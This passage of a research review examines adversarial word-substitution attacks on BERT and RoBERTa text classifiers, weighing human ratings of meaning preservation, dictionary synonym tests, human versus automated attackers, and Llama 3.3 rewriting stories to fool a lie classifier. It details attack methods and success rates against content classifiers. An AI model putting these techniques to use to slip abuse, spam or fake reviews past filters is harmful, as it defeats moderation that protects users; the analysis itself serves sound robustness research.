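Dyrmishi and colleagues reply that phishing emails and fake news have to convince a reader. In *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi gives the example "You have win the lottery. Click here claim your prize," which many filters might let through but most users would hesitate to click. Dyrmishi adds that obviously altered abuse won't get past human moderators, which is a problem for ROCKET on any site where people review comments.

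Both sides require the harmful meaning to survive, and Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent and natural. The two sides still disagree about how much a reader's suspicion hurts the attacker, which depends on what the attacker wants from the reader. An insult succeeds once the target understands it, whereas a phishing email fails unless someone clicks the link.

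The survey's 378 participants judged whether a computer had altered film and restaurant reviews. Their answers don't show how many people would refuse to click on a link in an altered email, since a reader might blame a strange phrase on a bad translation and still believe the message. A proper test of whether the alterations put readers off would measure whether altered phishing emails get fewer clicks, or altered fake reviews sell fewer products, than the originals.

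The results may also be out of date for attackers who use newer tools. Dyrmishi's post notes that the survey came before the recent surge in large language models, which can write fluent text that may look far less suspicious than the output of the nine attacks.

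## Judging each substitution on its own

When readers reject an altered text, their answer doesn't show which substitutions were responsible. Hauser and colleagues had people rate the substitutions one at a time, and Chiang and Lee checked substitutions against a dictionary. Both groups judged the attacks much more harshly than researchers who surveyed readers by asking them to label the texts.

### Ratings of single swaps

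Hauser and colleagues ran four attacks against BERT, on Yelp reviews and AG News items. They took 100 swaps from each attack and showed workers on Mechanical Turk only the two words. They showed another 100 from each attack inside an 11-word stretch of text, with the original above the altered version and the changed word highlighted. The workers rated how strongly they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 5 meaning "somewhat agree" and 6 meaning "agree". Ten workers rated each pair shown alone, and five rated each pair in context.

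In a trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, presumably because both words fit the same sentences. Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that a word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning. They also included pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", to catch careless workers.

| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Above 5, words alone | Above 5, in context | Above 6, in context |
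|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% | 2% |

TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its swaps passed. With only 100 swaps in context per attack, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 17% to 33%. The bar is also fairly high, because it applies to the average rating. If three workers answer "agree" and two answer "somewhat disagree", the average is 4.8 and the swap fails, although most workers accepted it.

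Workers judged PWWS's substitutions about as favorably as TextFooler's when they saw only the words, but much less favorably than TextFooler's when they saw the sentence. Hauser and colleagues conclude that PWWS's WordNet synonyms are often related to a meaning the original word doesn't have in that sentence. BERT-Attack and BAE choose words that fit the context, but workers rejected nearly all of their substitutions, whether or not they saw the sentence.

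### From swaps to whole texts

An attack usually replaces several words, and Hauser and colleagues call the altered text valid only if every swap in it is acceptable. They assume that each swap has the same chance p of being acceptable, whatever happened to the other words. For TextFooler, p is 0.24, so two swaps are both acceptable 0.24 × 0.24 = 5.8% of the time, and three are all acceptable 1.4% of the time. To get a figure for the whole attack, they weight these chances by how many texts have each number of swaps:

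valid share = (share of texts with 1 swap) × p + (share with 2 swaps) × p² + (share with 3 swaps) × p³ + …

This gives the share of successful attacks that preserve the meaning as about 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. The paper's headline result is therefore that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve the meaning.

The TextFooler estimate is easy to check roughly. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training texts, 26% of the altered Yelp reviews and 11% of the altered news items differed from the original by only one or two words. Even if each of those had one swap and every other text had three, the formula would give about 7% for Yelp and 4% for news. Most texts have far more than three swaps. TextFooler replaced 16% of the words in an average Yelp review, or roughly seven words, and 24% in an average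 news item, or roughly ten.

The formula is therefore very sensitive to how many words an attack changes. Readers accepted PWWS's swaps barely half as often as TextFooler's, yet the two attacks end up with similar shares of valid texts, probably because PWWS changes fewer words. In the news items that Chiang and Lee examined, PWWS replaced about 18% of the words and TextFooler about 23%.

### Whether the swaps in a text are independent

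Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that swaps in the same text aren't independent, but argue that treating them as independent, if anything, biases their estimate in the attacks' favor. Neither of their two reasons is very convincing.

All the attacks except PWWS favor high sentence similarity when choosing the swap that completes the attack, so this last swap tends to be milder than the earlier ones. In a long text, this makes the formula's result too high, because a product of chances with a fixed average is largest when all the chances are equal. But in a text with only one swap, that swap is also the last, so it tends to be one of the milder ones.

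Suppose that 45% of TextFooler's final swaps are acceptable, but only 21% of its earlier ones. The average across texts with eight swaps is then 24%, as in the survey. A one-swap text would be valid 45% of the time, compared with 24% under the formula, and a two-swap text 9.5% of the time, compared with 5.8%. The formula would overestimate validity only for texts with six or more swaps, almost none of which would be valid anyway. Most valid texts have one or two swaps, so if final swaps are more acceptable than earlier ones, the estimate of 4% is too low.

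The other reason is that people are probably less willing to say that a text has kept its meaning when it contains several changes, even if each change is acceptable alone. Hauser and colleagues call this an assumption, and it is plausible because small shifts can add up. But this reasoning replaces their definition of validity with one in which readers judge the whole text. Those readers might also accept a text with one bad substitution for an unimportant word. When Dyrmishi and colleagues asked about whole texts, those altered by TextFooler scored near the middle of the scale for preserving meaning, which is better than a failure rate of 96% would suggest.

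A bigger problem is that acceptability probably varies from text to text. An attack can find more decent synonyms for a review in everyday words than for a news item full of names. A mild swap may also be enough to fool a classifier that was nearly undecided, while fooling a confident one would take a drastic swap. Good swaps would then cluster in the same texts, and more texts would be fully valid than the formula predicts. In this table, 24% of swaps are acceptable in every column.

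| Swaps per text | Every text has a 24% chance per swap | Half the texts have 44%, half have 4% | 24% of texts have only good swaps, the rest have none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 9.8% | 24% |
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.3% | 24% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 0.07% | 24% |

The last column is an extreme case, but the middle one is plausible, and for three swaps it triples the share of valid texts. If every text had the same number of swaps, at most 24% of them could be valid. That limit would be higher if the good swaps were mostly in texts with few swaps, as they may well be.

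So the true share of TextFooler's texts in which readers accept every swap could be several times the estimated 4%. Most of its texts probably still contain at least one swap that readers reject. Researchers could settle this by having people rate every swap in each text and counting the texts with no rejected swaps.

### Synonyms in the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee looked for the cause of these poor ratings in the lists that attacks draw replacements from. In a film review that says "I highly recommend it", the verb means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". But "recommend" can also mean to push for something, as when a travel agent recommends staying at home, and WordNet's synonyms for that sense are "urge" and "advocate". An attack that pools synonyms for all senses may therefore produce "I highly urge it".

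To find out how often this happens, they took 4,140 news items that PWWS had altered to fool BERT, containing 26,600 swapped words. Software determined which WordNet sense each original word had in its sentence. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for that sense, while 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense of the word. Another 3.8% were different forms of the same word, which mostly keep the meaning but break the grammar. (An appendix to the paper gives 16.2% and 73.2% for what appears to be the same set of attacks, which doesn't change the picture.)

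Some of the wrong-sense swaps are absurd. In a story about the poisoning of a Ukrainian presidential candidate, "a scientist who analyzed his blood" became "a scientist who analyzed his lineage".

The exact percentages deserve less trust, because no person checked the senses. *The risk of sub-optimal use of Open Source NLP Software* (2018) describes a standard collection of test texts in which words have 5.9 senses on average. If every sense had equally many synonyms, an attack that picked synonyms at random would match the right sense about 17% of the time, close to what Chiang and Lee found. But software that assigned senses at random would produce the same figure, even if the attack had always matched the right sense. WordNet also separates senses that are very close in meaning, so a synonym for the "wrong" sense is sometimes a good replacement.

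The ratings by Hauser and colleagues are better evidence that substitutes matching the wrong sense of a word are a real problem. Their workers used no dictionary and rated PWWS substitutions more than a point lower on average when they could see the sentence.

### Whether a good replacement has to be a synonym

Chiang and Lee also applied their test to TextFooler. On the same news dataset, only 0.8% of its swaps were synonyms for the original word as used in the text, and 3.3% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. About 91% were classed as "others", words that WordNet lists as neither synonyms nor antonyms of the original and that aren't other forms of it. Chiang and Lee treat these as invalid. They concede that a WordNet synonym can also be a bad replacement, but they consider synonymy a minimum requirement.

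That premise is doubtful. Most readers would probably accept "I highly suggest it", even though "suggest" is in neither list for "recommend".

In *What Substitutes Tell Us*, Kremer, Erk and colleagues (2014) provide a large-scale test of the premise. They asked crowdworkers to replace more than 15,000 words in news and fiction with others that "would not change the meaning". Only 9.4% of the proposed words were WordNet synonyms of the original. About 20% were more general or more specific terms, and 68.9% were in WordNet but had none of these relations to the original. *A Comparative Study of Lexical Substitution Approaches based on Neural Language Models* (2020) also found many unrelated words among people's replacements, both in this collection and in an older one.

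Many of these replacements depend on the sentence. Kremer and colleagues give two passages in which "charge" means a person in someone's care. People suggested "protégé" for a friend's "surprising young charge", but "underling" for the charges of a character who growls a warning at them. A dictionary that lists one set of synonyms per sense can't capture that difference. When Kremer and colleagues checked the replacements for ten words by hand, they found only 2.7% to be mistakes.

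Other annotators rated the same collection much less favorably. Lee, Donahue and colleagues (2021) sampled it for *Swords* and asked up to ten annotators per replacement whether they would consider using it if they had written the sentence. For 75.7% of the replacements, half or fewer of the annotators said they would. Four people had suggested replacing "man" with "kid" in "Listen, man, he's not there!", but none of the later annotators would have used it.

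Even this stricter standard doesn't rescue the premise. If about 24% of people's replacements are acceptable and only 9.4% are WordNet synonyms, then roughly three-fifths of the acceptable ones, at least, are not WordNet synonyms. (The two percentages come from overlapping but different samples, so this is approximate.)

The result also makes the ratings by Hauser and colleagues harder to interpret. Their workers accepted 24% of TextFooler's swaps, and the annotators for *Swords* accepted about 24% of replacements suggested by people. The match is a coincidence, because wanting to use a word is a much stricter test than agreeing that it preserves the meaning. But Hauser and colleagues included no human replacements in their survey, so nobody knows what share of a careful person's replacements their workers would have accepted. It would surely have been higher than 24%, and perhaps well below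 100%.

*Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (Vladika, Meisenbacher and Matthes, 2025) gives more direct evidence that people can prefer words outside WordNet's lists. The paper describes a program that suggests replacements and discards any that WordNet lists as synonyms. The researchers asked 21 colleagues to choose the most suitable replacements from three sources. Participants picked the program's suggestions 44% of the time, compared with 33% for the most popular suggestions in the collection by Kremer and colleagues. However, half the questions hid the original word, so those answers show only which word fitted the sentence.

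The dictionary test also ranks the attacks in the wrong order. By that test, 20.2% of PWWS's swaps are synonyms in the right sense, compared with 0.8% of TextFooler's. But workers who saw the swaps in context accepted 24% of TextFooler's and only 13% of PWWS's.

Chiang and Lee are still right that most of the "others" are bad. In one of their examples, TextFooler turned a private space team's "manned rocket" into a "desolate bomb". They acknowledge that they didn't have people rate this category, and say the results would be interesting. The evidence from Hauser and colleagues suggests that people would reject most of these words but accept far more than would pass the dictionary check.

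### Why the label survives

In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers still gave the right label to about 86% of the texts that TextFooler had altered. At first, this seems to contradict the finding that the attack ruins the meaning of nearly every text it alters.

Hauser and colleagues highlighted the changed word, as Morris and colleagues had done, which probably explains part of the gap. Two members of Hauser's team had earlier used a less demanding test on their own attack. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, workers labeled altered film reviews only 2% less accurately than the originals. The paper concludes that the attack mostly preserves content and sentiment, but the workers' labels are evidence only about sentiment.

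The gap exists mainly because a text can lose much of its meaning and still keep its label. A swap fails the test of meaning if it alters anything a reader cares about, but it changes the label only if it overturns the evidence for that label, and most reviews contain several pieces of evidence. For example, "I highly urge it" is a poor paraphrase of "I highly recommend it", but readers would still take it as positive.

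The two results can be far apart even for the same attack. Suppose an attack makes eight swaps in every text, and each swap has a 24% chance of preserving the meaning and only a 2% chance of reversing the label. If the swaps are independent, about 85% of the texts keep their label (0.98⁸), but only about one in 90,000 has eight acceptable swaps (0.24⁸). The 2% is invented and independence is as doubtful here as before, but the example shows how both surveys could be right.

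The attacks also rank in the same order whether people rate single swaps in context, rate the meaning of whole texts or assign labels. TextFooler comes first, followed by PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that attacks that preserve meaning better tend to preserve the label better too. The results for BAE hardly conflict, because readers in their survey labeled its texts little better than chance.

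Altered texts keep their label more often than their meaning, but the size of the gap depends on the task and on the answers people can give. In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) had five workers rate each of 5,581 texts altered by twelve attacks, some of which misspell words instead of replacing them. About 81% of abusive comments kept their label, but only about half of the sentiment texts did. In one sentiment text, an attack had changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The workers used a five-point scale, and Asthana and colleagues counted a text as losing its label if its median rating was neutral, which is a stricter test than a choice between "positive" and "negative".

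Researchers can ask survey participants about meaning and label separately. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (2022) describes a survey in which 60 volunteers decided in one task whether the changes preserved a text's meaning, and in another whether any change flipped the sentiment of the part it altered. With both answers for the same texts, researchers can count how many changed in meaning but not in sentiment.

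The distinction is especially clear with news topics, because a story's details can change without changing its topic. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* includes an item about the Senate passing a space tourism bill on a Wednesday. The attack A2T changed the day to Thursday and made three milder swaps, such as "visits" for "tours". The paper calls the new day a factual change, and a careful rater would have to say that the meaning is different. But the item is still about space tourism, so a classifier that assigns it to a new topic because of these swaps has made a mistake.

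Under Hauser and colleagues' definition, that item is among the 96% to 99% of attacks that are invalid, even though it exposes an error. Their figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many attacks fail to find a fault in the classifier. If the task were to check the story against the Senate's records, changing the day could make a true report false, and a classifier that changed its answer would then be right.

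## People carrying out the attack themselves

Readers reject most of the word swaps that attack programs make, but a person might be able to fool a classifier with better ones. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, had people attack a film-review classifier by hand and compared the results with those of four programs.

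### The experiment

The attackers were 43 workers on Mechanical Turk, who first did three easier tasks as preparation. They wrote reviews with a given sentiment, then wrote reviews that the classifier would get wrong. In the third task, they tried to change the classifier's prediction for existing IMDb reviews by replacing single words, without having to keep the meaning or grammar. The fourth task, which was the actual experiment, was the same except that they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. They could not add or delete words. Each worker attacked four reviews, and technical errors spoiled two attempts, leaving 170.

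The classifier was a version of RoBERTa that labeled 93.8% of test reviews correctly. Workers had to submit at least 15 rounds of changes per review, and after each round they saw the classifier's new prediction and confidence. The interface also colored each word by its importance, measured by how much the classifier's confidence changed when a meaningless token replaced the word. Workers could turn the coloring off.

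Mozes and colleagues ran TextFooler, BAE, PSO and a faster version of the genetic attack on the same reviews. For each human attempt, they kept the first version that changed the prediction or, if none did, the one that lowered the classifier's confidence most. They recruited new readers on Prolific. One group rated each text's sentiment from 1 to 5, and another rated how natural it sounded. Each text received three or four ratings on average. A text counted as keeping its sentiment if its average rating was on the same side of 3 as the original label. They left out texts that averaged exactly 3.

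| Attacker | Changed the prediction | Of those, kept the sentiment | Fall in naturalness (points) | Words replaced | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 0.50 | 7.5% | 10.9 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 0.67 | 8.4% | 515 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | −0.16 | 6.9% | 3,558 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 0.20 | 4.0% | 293 |
| PSO | 100.0% | 82% | 0.17 | 5.4% | 140,956 |

The last three columns are averages for texts that changed the prediction and kept their sentiment.

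People changed the classifier's prediction for about 83 reviews, but in 42% of those cases readers no longer agreed with the original label, so the attack hadn't exposed a mistake. When people failed to change the prediction, 90% of their texts kept the original sentiment, so many of their successes came from changing the opinion expressed in the review. Overall, people produced a sentiment-preserving attack for about 28% of the reviews, and TextFooler did so for about 92%.

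Among successful texts that kept their sentiment, people's texts did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any of the four programs. This is only weak evidence that they were equally natural, because fewer than 50 human texts were left to compare. The estimated difference between people and the genetic attack was medium-sized and favored the program, but the margin of error ran from a very large difference in the program's favor to a slight one in people's favor. A grammar checker found more errors than in the original in 35% of people's texts, compared with 22% for PSO, 57% for TextFooler and 92% for BAE.

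People's clearest advantage seems to be that they needed only 10.9 queries, though Mozes and colleagues note that this count excludes the queries used to color the words. At one query per word, coloring a typical 215-word IMDb review once would bring the total to about 226, not far below BAE's 293. If the interface recalculated the colors after every round, the total would be over 2,000. People thought of good replacements without testing dozens of candidates on the classifier, but a program had already done much of the searching for the words that mattered.

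### One review, five versions

In one of the 170 reviews, the reviewer recommends a film to anyone who has trouble sleeping and calls it "one of the dullest movies" they have seen. The attackers changed the review as follows:

| Version | Changes | Prediction | Sentiment (1 to 5) | Naturalness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | Negative | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| Person | dullest → simplest, boggles → amazes, neat → clever, sweet → delightful, and three others | Positive | 1.4 | 4.3 |
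| TextFooler | dullest → neatest | Positive | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| BAE | dullest → liest | Positive | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| PSO | dullest → deepest | Positive | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Genetic attack | pop → dad, movies → cinema, seen → observed, and eleven others | Negative | 1.8 | 1.5 |

TextFooler's swap turns an insult into praise, and the workers who rated single swaps for Hauser and colleagues would surely have rejected it. But people who read the whole review still gave it the lowest possible sentiment score, because it kept the jokes about falling asleep. The attack is therefore valid by the standard of label preservation, and it exposes a fault in the classifier, which gave one word more weight than a paragraph of complaints.

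The programs probably did so well on sentiment because the reviews were long. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers labeled BAE's short, heavily altered texts little better than chance. In this study, BAE replaced 4% of the words in full reviews, and 82% of its texts that fooled the classifier kept their sentiment.

The person replaced "dullest" with "simplest", which is a fairer substitute than "neatest". But the person also made six other changes, and several of them make the review a little more positive.

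### Which words people replaced

In 2022, Mozes and colleagues reanalyzed the same data to study how people chose their words. They included only texts that had kept their sentiment, whether or not the attack had succeeded.

| Attacker | Replaced words that carry sentiment | Substitutes that carry sentiment | How many times rarer the substitutes were, roughly | Similarity of the two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
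| People | 22.9% | 20.7% | 1.8 | 0.53 |
| TextFooler | 19.8% | 14.2% | 12 | 0.43 |
| Genetic attack | 19.7% | 14.3% | 4.5 | 0.56 |
| BAE | 16.5% | 4.3% | 7 | 0.31 |
| PSO | 21.8% | 20.8% | 11 | 0.34 |

The first two columns use a standard list of words with positive or negative sentiment. People replaced such words slightly more often than the programs did, but only the difference from BAE was statistically significant. The difference in rarity is much larger. People's substitutes were nearly as common as the words they replaced, so the classifier's trouble with rare words probably explains little of their success. Similarity, measured as cosine similarity between counter-fitted word vectors, averaged 0.48 in people's successful texts and 0.56 in their unsuccessful ones, so people also tended to succeed with substitutes less similar to the original words.

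Mozes and colleagues tested whether people followed the importance scores that the interface displayed as colors. The correlation between a word's score and the round in which someone replaced it was −0.05, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that people always started with the most important words. But the correlation covers only replaced words, so a worker who replaced nothing but brightly colored words, in no particular order, would also have a correlation near 0. Testing whether people preferred important words would require comparing the words they replaced with the words they left alone.

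There was a stronger correlation between the average importance of the words someone replaced in a review and the attack's chance of success (r = 0.26). Mozes and colleagues take this as a sign that people tend to use the importance scores. It could equally come from the classifier, since replacing a word on which the prediction depends will lower the classifier's confidence regardless of who picks it or why. The correlation is also modest, accounting for about 7% of the variation in success.

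People changed words near the start and end of a review more often than words in the middle. Mozes and colleagues suggest that readers pay more attention to those parts. But TextFooler's changes followed a similar pattern even though it doesn't read from beginning to end, so another possibility is that reviewers tend to put their opinions at the start and end.

The experiment is a poor way to find out which words people consider relevant. The workers could see which words mattered to the classifier, so their choices reflect its scores as well as their own judgment. They also had a reason to pick words that are easy to replace. Someone who changes "trouble" to "difficulty" may have just thought of a synonym, without believing that "trouble" makes the review negative. Either influence could explain why about 77% of the words people replaced were not on the sentiment list.

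The data also cover only 43 people and one set of film reviews, and they don't record how well each person knew English. In a better test of relevance, people would mark the words that support the label before seeing any classifier output, and half of them would then carry out the attack without the coloring.

### Why people did not do better

Mozes and colleagues conclude that replacing single words while meeting all the constraints may be unrealistic even for people, and suggest that researchers consider changing whole phrases. The other tasks partly support this. The same workers fooled the classifier with 80% of the reviews they wrote themselves, and changed its prediction for 86% of existing reviews when they could replace words freely. Their success rate fell to 49% only when they had to preserve meaning and grammar. But the 86% includes reviews in which someone turned an insult into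 a compliment, and a good classifier should change its prediction for those.

TextFooler's results also count against the conclusion. If an attack only has to keep the sentiment, TextFooler found a valid one for more than nine in ten of the same reviews, so the task can't be hard for every attacker. Keeping the full meaning may still be hard. The surveys of single swaps suggest it is, but Mozes and colleagues didn't ask their readers about meaning.

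Another explanation is that the workers were not trying very hard, or had not understood the task. They received a flat $12.40 for a job that Mozes and colleagues expected to take less than an hour, but the fourth task took them 111 minutes on average, though the times varied so much that some people had probably left the page open while doing something else. Some of their swaps suggest they were ignoring the instructions. The 2022 analysis lists "best" changed to "worst", "love" to "hate" and "idiotic" to "excellent". Few people trying to keep the meaning would choose these, though the third task, which the workers had just finished, would have allowed them.

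About 35 of the successful human texts lost their sentiment. Each worker attacked four reviews, so as few as nine careless workers could have produced them all. Someone could check the public data to see whether the failures are concentrated among a few workers.

The scoring may also have made people look worse. Mozes and colleagues kept the first text that changed the classifier's prediction. If a worker changed it with a crude swap in the third round, then undid that swap and found a subtler one in the tenth, readers would have judged only the crude version.

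Mozes and colleagues also gave the fourth task to academic researchers with experience of language-processing models, who changed the prediction even less often than the crowdworkers did. This makes lack of expertise a less likely reason for the crowdworkers' low success rate, but it doesn't settle whether the crowdworkers were careless about meaning. Researchers who took the constraints seriously would have given up more often and preserved the sentiment more often, but the paper reports neither their exact success rate nor any ratings of their texts.

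People also had far fewer tries than the programs. Mozes and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could work through thousands of versions of a review, and they suggest testing the programs with the same number of attempts as people had. TextFooler's lead would probably be much smaller without the hundreds of queries it used.

### Writing freely against a model

In other projects, people write new text to fool a model instead of replacing single words. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), crowdworkers did this for textual entailment. Each worker saw a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and tried to write a sentence that fitted the label but that the model would get wrong. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round of the project and ten in later ones.

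Writers earned a bonus only if the model was wrong and other people confirmed the label. The model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.54% of examples, but at least two people confirmed the error on only 9.52% of all examples. Even with the bonus, about half of the apparent successes failed the check, a little more than the 42% that lost their sentiment in the film-review experiment. This suggests that better incentives alone don't solve the problem, although people often find it harder to agree on textual entailment than on the sentiment of a review. The overall success rates are not comparable, because Nie and colleagues counted each sentence a writer submitted, whereas Mozes and colleagues counted each review once, after many rounds of changes.

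*DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the film-review task. Workers edited sentences from real reviews, or at first wrote their own, to fool a classifier that could answer "positive", "negative" or "neutral". Five other people then labeled each sentence. Workers succeeded about 19% of the time. Potts and colleagues attribute the low figure to the classifier being hard to fool, some workers misunderstanding the goal, and many writing sentences with mixed sentiment, which most raters labeled "mixed".

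Those mixed sentences show how much a success rate depends on what counts as an error. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which describes the online platform that hosted the project, reports an error rate of 35.00% on 19,975 sentiment examples. *DynaSent* contains exactly that many sentences from the platform. For about 17% of them, most raters chose "mixed", and that share is close to the gap between the two error rates. The higher rate probably counts those sentences as errors, since the classifier could not answer "mixed".

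Kiela and colleagues expected expert linguists to find many more errors than crowdworkers. Their figures are only loosely consistent with this. The highest confirmed error rate on the platform, 43.90%, was for hate speech, the task for which the organizers hired and trained their own writers, but they warn that rates for different tasks are not necessarily comparable. An expert who writes freely can use irony, idiom or an unusual sentence structure, but most of that knowledge is of little use to someone who can only swap one word for another. That may be why expertise did not help the researchers who attacked film reviews.

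### People against a language model

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) again compares human and automated attackers, using a different task and a newer kind of program. Two of the researchers also worked on the lie-detection experiment with GPT-4o. The classifier again labeled autobiographical stories as true or invented, and was right 78% of the time. People and Meta's language model Llama 3.3 rewrote whole stories to reverse the label, keeping the meaning and roughly the same length. They had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each one.

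| Attacker | Invented story judged true | True story judged invented | How well the rewrite fits a summary of the events (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 3.15 |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% | 3.66 |

The original stories scored 3.56 for how well they fitted the summary. Human rewrites scored significantly lower, while Llama's did not differ significantly from the originals. Before calculating the success rates, Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-scoring human rewrites, nearly a quarter of the total, and none of Llama's.

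In both experiments, people changed the classifier's prediction about half the time and were worse than the best program at preserving what the text said. Pfründer and colleagues screened out participants who failed attention checks, so carelessness is less likely to explain their results. In the 2021 experiment, the sentiment ratings show that human changes stayed valid less often than automated ones, although Pfründer and colleagues describe it as showing the opposite.

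People were no longer more efficient than the automated attack. Llama took an average of 3.0 attempts to reach its lowest classifier confidence, while people took 4.5 to reach theirs. A language model can propose a fluent rewrite without searching through hundreds of candidates, so the large gap in queries that Mozes and colleagues found may have been specific to older attacks.

Llama was much better at making lies look true, but rewriting alone accounted for part of its success. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it only to paraphrase, without mentioning lies or a classifier, 35.4% of the invented stories changed to "true" on the first attempt, compared with 53.8% when they asked it to fool the classifier. Neither experiment had a similar control for people. Some of the film reviews might have changed label even if workers had replaced the same number of words without trying to fool the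 classifier.

The rewritten stories also give a better idea of what people themselves consider relevant, because they had no coloring to guide them. Pfründer and colleagues scored each text for features that psychologists associate with real memories, such as details of perception, time and place. The score rose by 0.81 points when people tried to make a lie look true and fell by 2.96 when they tried to make a true story look false. Llama raised it by more than two points in both cases, which may be why it almost never made a true story look invented. People seem to have had some idea of which features make a story believable, though they may have learned part of this during the task by watching the classifier's confidence change.

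## Automatic scores and language models as stand-ins for people

Checking the human attackers' texts required two more groups of readers. An attack that tries hundreds of candidates per text can't have people check each one, so it relies on automatic constraints. Researchers with thousands of finished texts to check have also begun using language models instead of people. Either method is useful only if it agrees with readers on altered texts, which can be much stranger than ordinary ones.

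### Sentence encoders

Chiang and Lee tested whether scores from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which TextFooler uses to compare sentences, change when a swap alters the meaning. They took news items that TextFooler had attacked and put their own substitutes in one to ten of the positions where it had replaced words. All the substitutes in an item came from the same category, such as synonyms for the right sense, synonyms for a wrong sense, antonyms, or random common words. They then compared the latest swap and the seven words on either side of it with the same stretch of the original.

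Replacing more words lowered the similarity score, but it made little difference whether the new words were right-sense synonyms, wrong-sense synonyms or antonyms. Even with random common words as replacements, the score mostly stayed above 0.80, and the minimum similarity score used in attacks is often about 0.85 or lower. The scores for different categories overlapped so much that no threshold could have separated good swaps from bad ones.

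The result for the two kinds of synonym is weaker than it looks, because software again chose the sense of each word, and its mistakes would have put some synonyms in the wrong group. The antonym result is better evidence, because an antonym is a bad replacement whichever sense the software chose. If an encoder scores "good" and "bad" as equally close to "fine", it can't be used to rule out substitutions that reverse a review's verdict.

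Chiang and Lee point out that most encoders are not trained to tell apart sentences that share nearly all their words. A newer encoder trained on a billion pairs of texts behaved much like the old one. Two encoders trained on a standard set of sentence-similarity ratings separated antonyms from synonyms better on average, though one still confused the two kinds of synonym. That encoder's distributor has marked it as outdated because its sentence vectors are poor. Comparing whole sentences instead of 15-word stretches raised the scores even further, presumably because one changed word then makes up less of the text.

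Word vectors have different weaknesses. Chiang and Lee measured how well a threshold on word similarity separates right-sense synonyms from each of the other categories. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Sorting score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Wrong-sense synonyms | 0.627 |
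| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

Counter-fitting pushes antonyms apart, so the vectors exclude them very well. The vectors exclude wrong-sense synonyms poorly because each word has only one vector for all its senses. The last score is below 0.5 because "marketed" is closer to "market" than most synonyms are. A stricter threshold therefore favors replacements that keep the meaning but break the grammar.

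### Why approval can rise with similarity

Hauser and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about the same two scores. They pooled the 400 swaps that workers had rated in context, sorted them into narrow bands of similarity, and calculated the share of each band that workers had accepted. Acceptance rose strongly with both word similarity and sentence similarity.

This is compatible with Chiang and Lee's results. Many of the 400 swaps came from BERT-Attack and BAE, which often insert words barely related to the original, and any reasonable score will rank most of those near the bottom. The correlation could come largely from these easy cases. The score might help little with the rest, as an invented example shows.

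| Similarity (invented) | Swaps | Accepted by people | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| Middle | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| High | 300 | 90 | 30% |

In this example, a swap in the top band is 15 times as likely to be acceptable as one in the bottom band. But if an attack used only the top band, 70% of its swaps would still be unacceptable, and it would miss 38 of the 128 acceptable ones. The example's overall acceptance rate of about 13% is close to the real rate of about 12%, or 47 of the 400 swaps workers judged.

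Some of the correlation may also reflect differences between the attacks. TextFooler requires a minimum word similarity and got the best ratings, while BERT-Attack has no such requirement and got poor ones. Pooling swaps from both attacks would produce a correlation even if similarity were useless for comparing two of TextFooler's own swaps. Hauser and colleagues warn that the exact percentages should be interpreted with care, because they analyzed the two scores separately even though the scores are related.

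BAE relies on sentence similarity alone. It has the highest similarity threshold of the four attacks, yet workers rejected nearly all of its swaps. The threshold did weaken the attack, which fooled BERT on 14% of news items, compared with 79% for the otherwise similar BERT-Attack. But the swaps that passed the threshold were no better than BERT-Attack's.

When Hauser and colleagues also required a word-vector similarity above 0.5, BAE's success rate on news fell to 0.32%. Nearly all its earlier successes must therefore have included a word that passed the encoder's check but would have failed the word-vector one. The two scores make different mistakes, so an attack that uses both will avoid some of the worst swaps, but neither score filters out synonyms for the wrong sense of a word.

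### Grammar checkers and readability formulas

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the grammar checker LanguageTool on altered texts and found errors in 17.7% of them. People who compared altered texts with their originals said the attack had added errors in 40.6% of cases.

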